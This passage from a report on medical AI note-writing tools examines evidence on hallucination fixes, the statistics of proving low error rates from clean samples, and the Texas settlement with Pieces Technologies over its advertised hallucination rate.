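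Nurses edited between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. The researchers didn't record whether an edit corrected a fact or changed the wording, so these figures don't measure how well the nurses caught errors. One hospital's counts of edited drafts are identical in October and November for all three shifts, which looks like a copying mistake. The average time per handover note fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes to 1.2–2.5 minutes. Much of that saving probably comes from not having to gather data by hand, but some could come from less careful reading. Chen and colleagues plan to compare the drafts with the final notes, which would help show whether nurses read less carefully.

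### Monitoring in live use

Fixes that work in tests may not work in practice. *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), by the British regulator MHRA, reports that controlled settings often can't reproduce the real-world performance of medical AI, which makes monitoring after release critical. The MHRA reached this conclusion through AI Airlock, a programme in which it worked with companies on the problems of regulating AI devices. One problem was how to handle updates. A possible solution is a plan, agreed in advance, that sets out which changes a company may make and how it will check them.

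Tortus, the scribe company behind the audit by Asgari and colleagues, took part in this programme and has published the largest set of before-and-after figures from real consultations. In *Hardening The Shell*, Khalil describes software that looks for unsupported statements in a finished note, then deletes or rewrites them. For example, if a patient takes paracetamol "when needed" and the note gives a dose of 500 mg twice daily, the software should remove the invented dose. Between September and December 2025, Tortus ran it in the background on more than 130,000 consultations. Detected hallucinations fell from 81,253 to 5,919, and the share of notes with none rose from 34% to 86%.

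These results are weaker than they look. The same automatic checkers found the errors, approved the corrections and counted the errors that remained, so any hallucination they couldn't detect is missing from both totals. Tortus acknowledges that deleting text can lose clinical context, but Khalil gives no count of omissions. The figures also can't all describe the same set of notes. If 14% of 130,000 notes still contained a hallucination, at least 18,200 hallucinations would remain, rather than 5,919.

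The trial also didn't change any patient's record, because clinicians continued to receive the uncorrected notes. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the trial didn't test the software's effect on care, even though it used real consultations. Tortus also compared its corrected notes with those of three competitors on 50 consultations. It found no hallucinations in 86% of its own notes, against 74% for the next best. That six-note gap could easily be due to chance, and Tortus had designed its software to score well with this kind of checker. The regulator didn't verify the companies' results either. MHRA's *Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies* (2026) states that the companies did all the testing and analysis themselves.

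A smaller study by Grolleau and colleagues (2026), summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, tested AI drafts with doctors treating real patients. During a ten-week pilot on a general medicine ward at Stanford Health Care, the system emailed drafts of patients' hospital histories overnight to the ward's 11 attending doctors, who could use, edit or ignore them. The researchers concluded that such systems may be usable with "minimal safety risk". However, the safety results came from the doctors' own reports, which leave out errors they didn't notice.

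The Taiwanese change is the only one of these fixes with good support from routine use, and that support comes mainly from the design, since no one measured the error rate. The evidence for better prompts, the stroke framework, retrieval in legal research tools and giving models clinical details when they read scans comes from tests. The evidence for automatic correction falls between tests and routine use. A hospital should treat a published improvement as a reason to try a fix, and then measure the result on its own notes.

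### What a clean sample can prove

After a fix, a hospital will usually check some notes and hope to find no serious errors. How much this proves depends on the number of notes. If a share p of all notes contains a serious error, the chance that n randomly chosen notes are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean sample of that size would occur less than 5% of the time.

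| Notes checked, all clean | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |

The best prompt in the tests by Asgari and colleagues produced no major omissions in 25 notes, but by this calculation up to 11% of its notes could still contain one. In the hazard log example, 600 clean notes give an upper bound of 0.5%, which is low enough for the "very low" category, though 300 would only just have been enough.

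A single serious error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a company that finds one has to check roughly 474,000 notes instead of 300,000 to support a claim of less than 1 in 100,000. The formula assumes that the sample is random and that the checkers recognise every serious error. If they caught only a third, as the doctors in the patient-message experiment did, they would need to read 900,000 notes without finding a serious error. The result applies only to the version of the software that wrote the notes, so the company has to start again when it changes the model.

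Showing that a fix has reduced an error takes a large sample too. Suppose an invented allergy appears in 2% of notes and a new prompt halves the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the hospital would need to check about 2,300 notes from before the change and 2,300 from after it. Checking only the allergy line against the recording would be much quicker than auditing whole notes.

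### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Companies can advertise error rates far too low for an ordinary audit to confirm. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software for summarising hospital patients' conditions and treatment for staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024, the state's attorney general announced a settlement with the company over this and similar claims. The Texas Attorney General's press release (2024) called the figures "likely inaccurate" and said at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data.

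Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces denied any wrongdoing, said it had represented its hallucination rate accurately and accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement. The settlement included no financial penalty. The press release didn't give a corrected error rate, so the case doesn't establish how often the software was wrong.

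By the sampling bound, supporting the claim would have required reviewers to read about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries without finding one severe hallucination. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person. The company had enough summaries to sample from, since it had generated more than 5.4 million by the time of the settlement. At a rate of just under 1 per 100,000, up to 54 of those 5.4 million would have contained a severe hallucination.

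In an earlier press release, when it had produced one million summaries, Pieces Technologies reported a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%. About 3,000 summaries without a severe hallucination could support that figure. The company later claimed a rate a hundred times lower, which would require about 300,000. Its chief executive also said it was on track for less than one error in a million, which would require about three million.

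The rate also depends on what the company counts as severe and on whether it counts errors before or after a human reviewer has corrected the draft. Pieces said it used human supervision to keep its rate low. A rate measured after correction may fairly describe what reaches the hospital, but it is a poor measure of how often the model itself makes errors.

The settlement mainly requires the company to explain such figures. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists these terms:

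- If Pieces advertises a measure of accuracy, it must explain what the measure means and how it calculated it. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim.
- It must not mislead customers about the accuracy of its products or how it tests and monitors them.
- It must tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable limitations, including risks to patients, and about misuses that make errors more likely.
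- It must document the type of data and models it used to train its products and explain what the products are for.

The agreement lasts five years, although the company told HIPAA Journal that the attorney general could rescind it on request after one year. It binds only Pieces, and the terms that WilmerHale describes don't include a minimum sample size. Pieces could therefore comply by disclosing that it had checked 500 notes, and the hospital would have to work out that even finding no errors in them supports only the claim that the error rate is below 0.6%. To work out such a limit for any product, a buyer needs to know how many notes people checked, how they chose them, what they counted as severe and how many severe errors they found.
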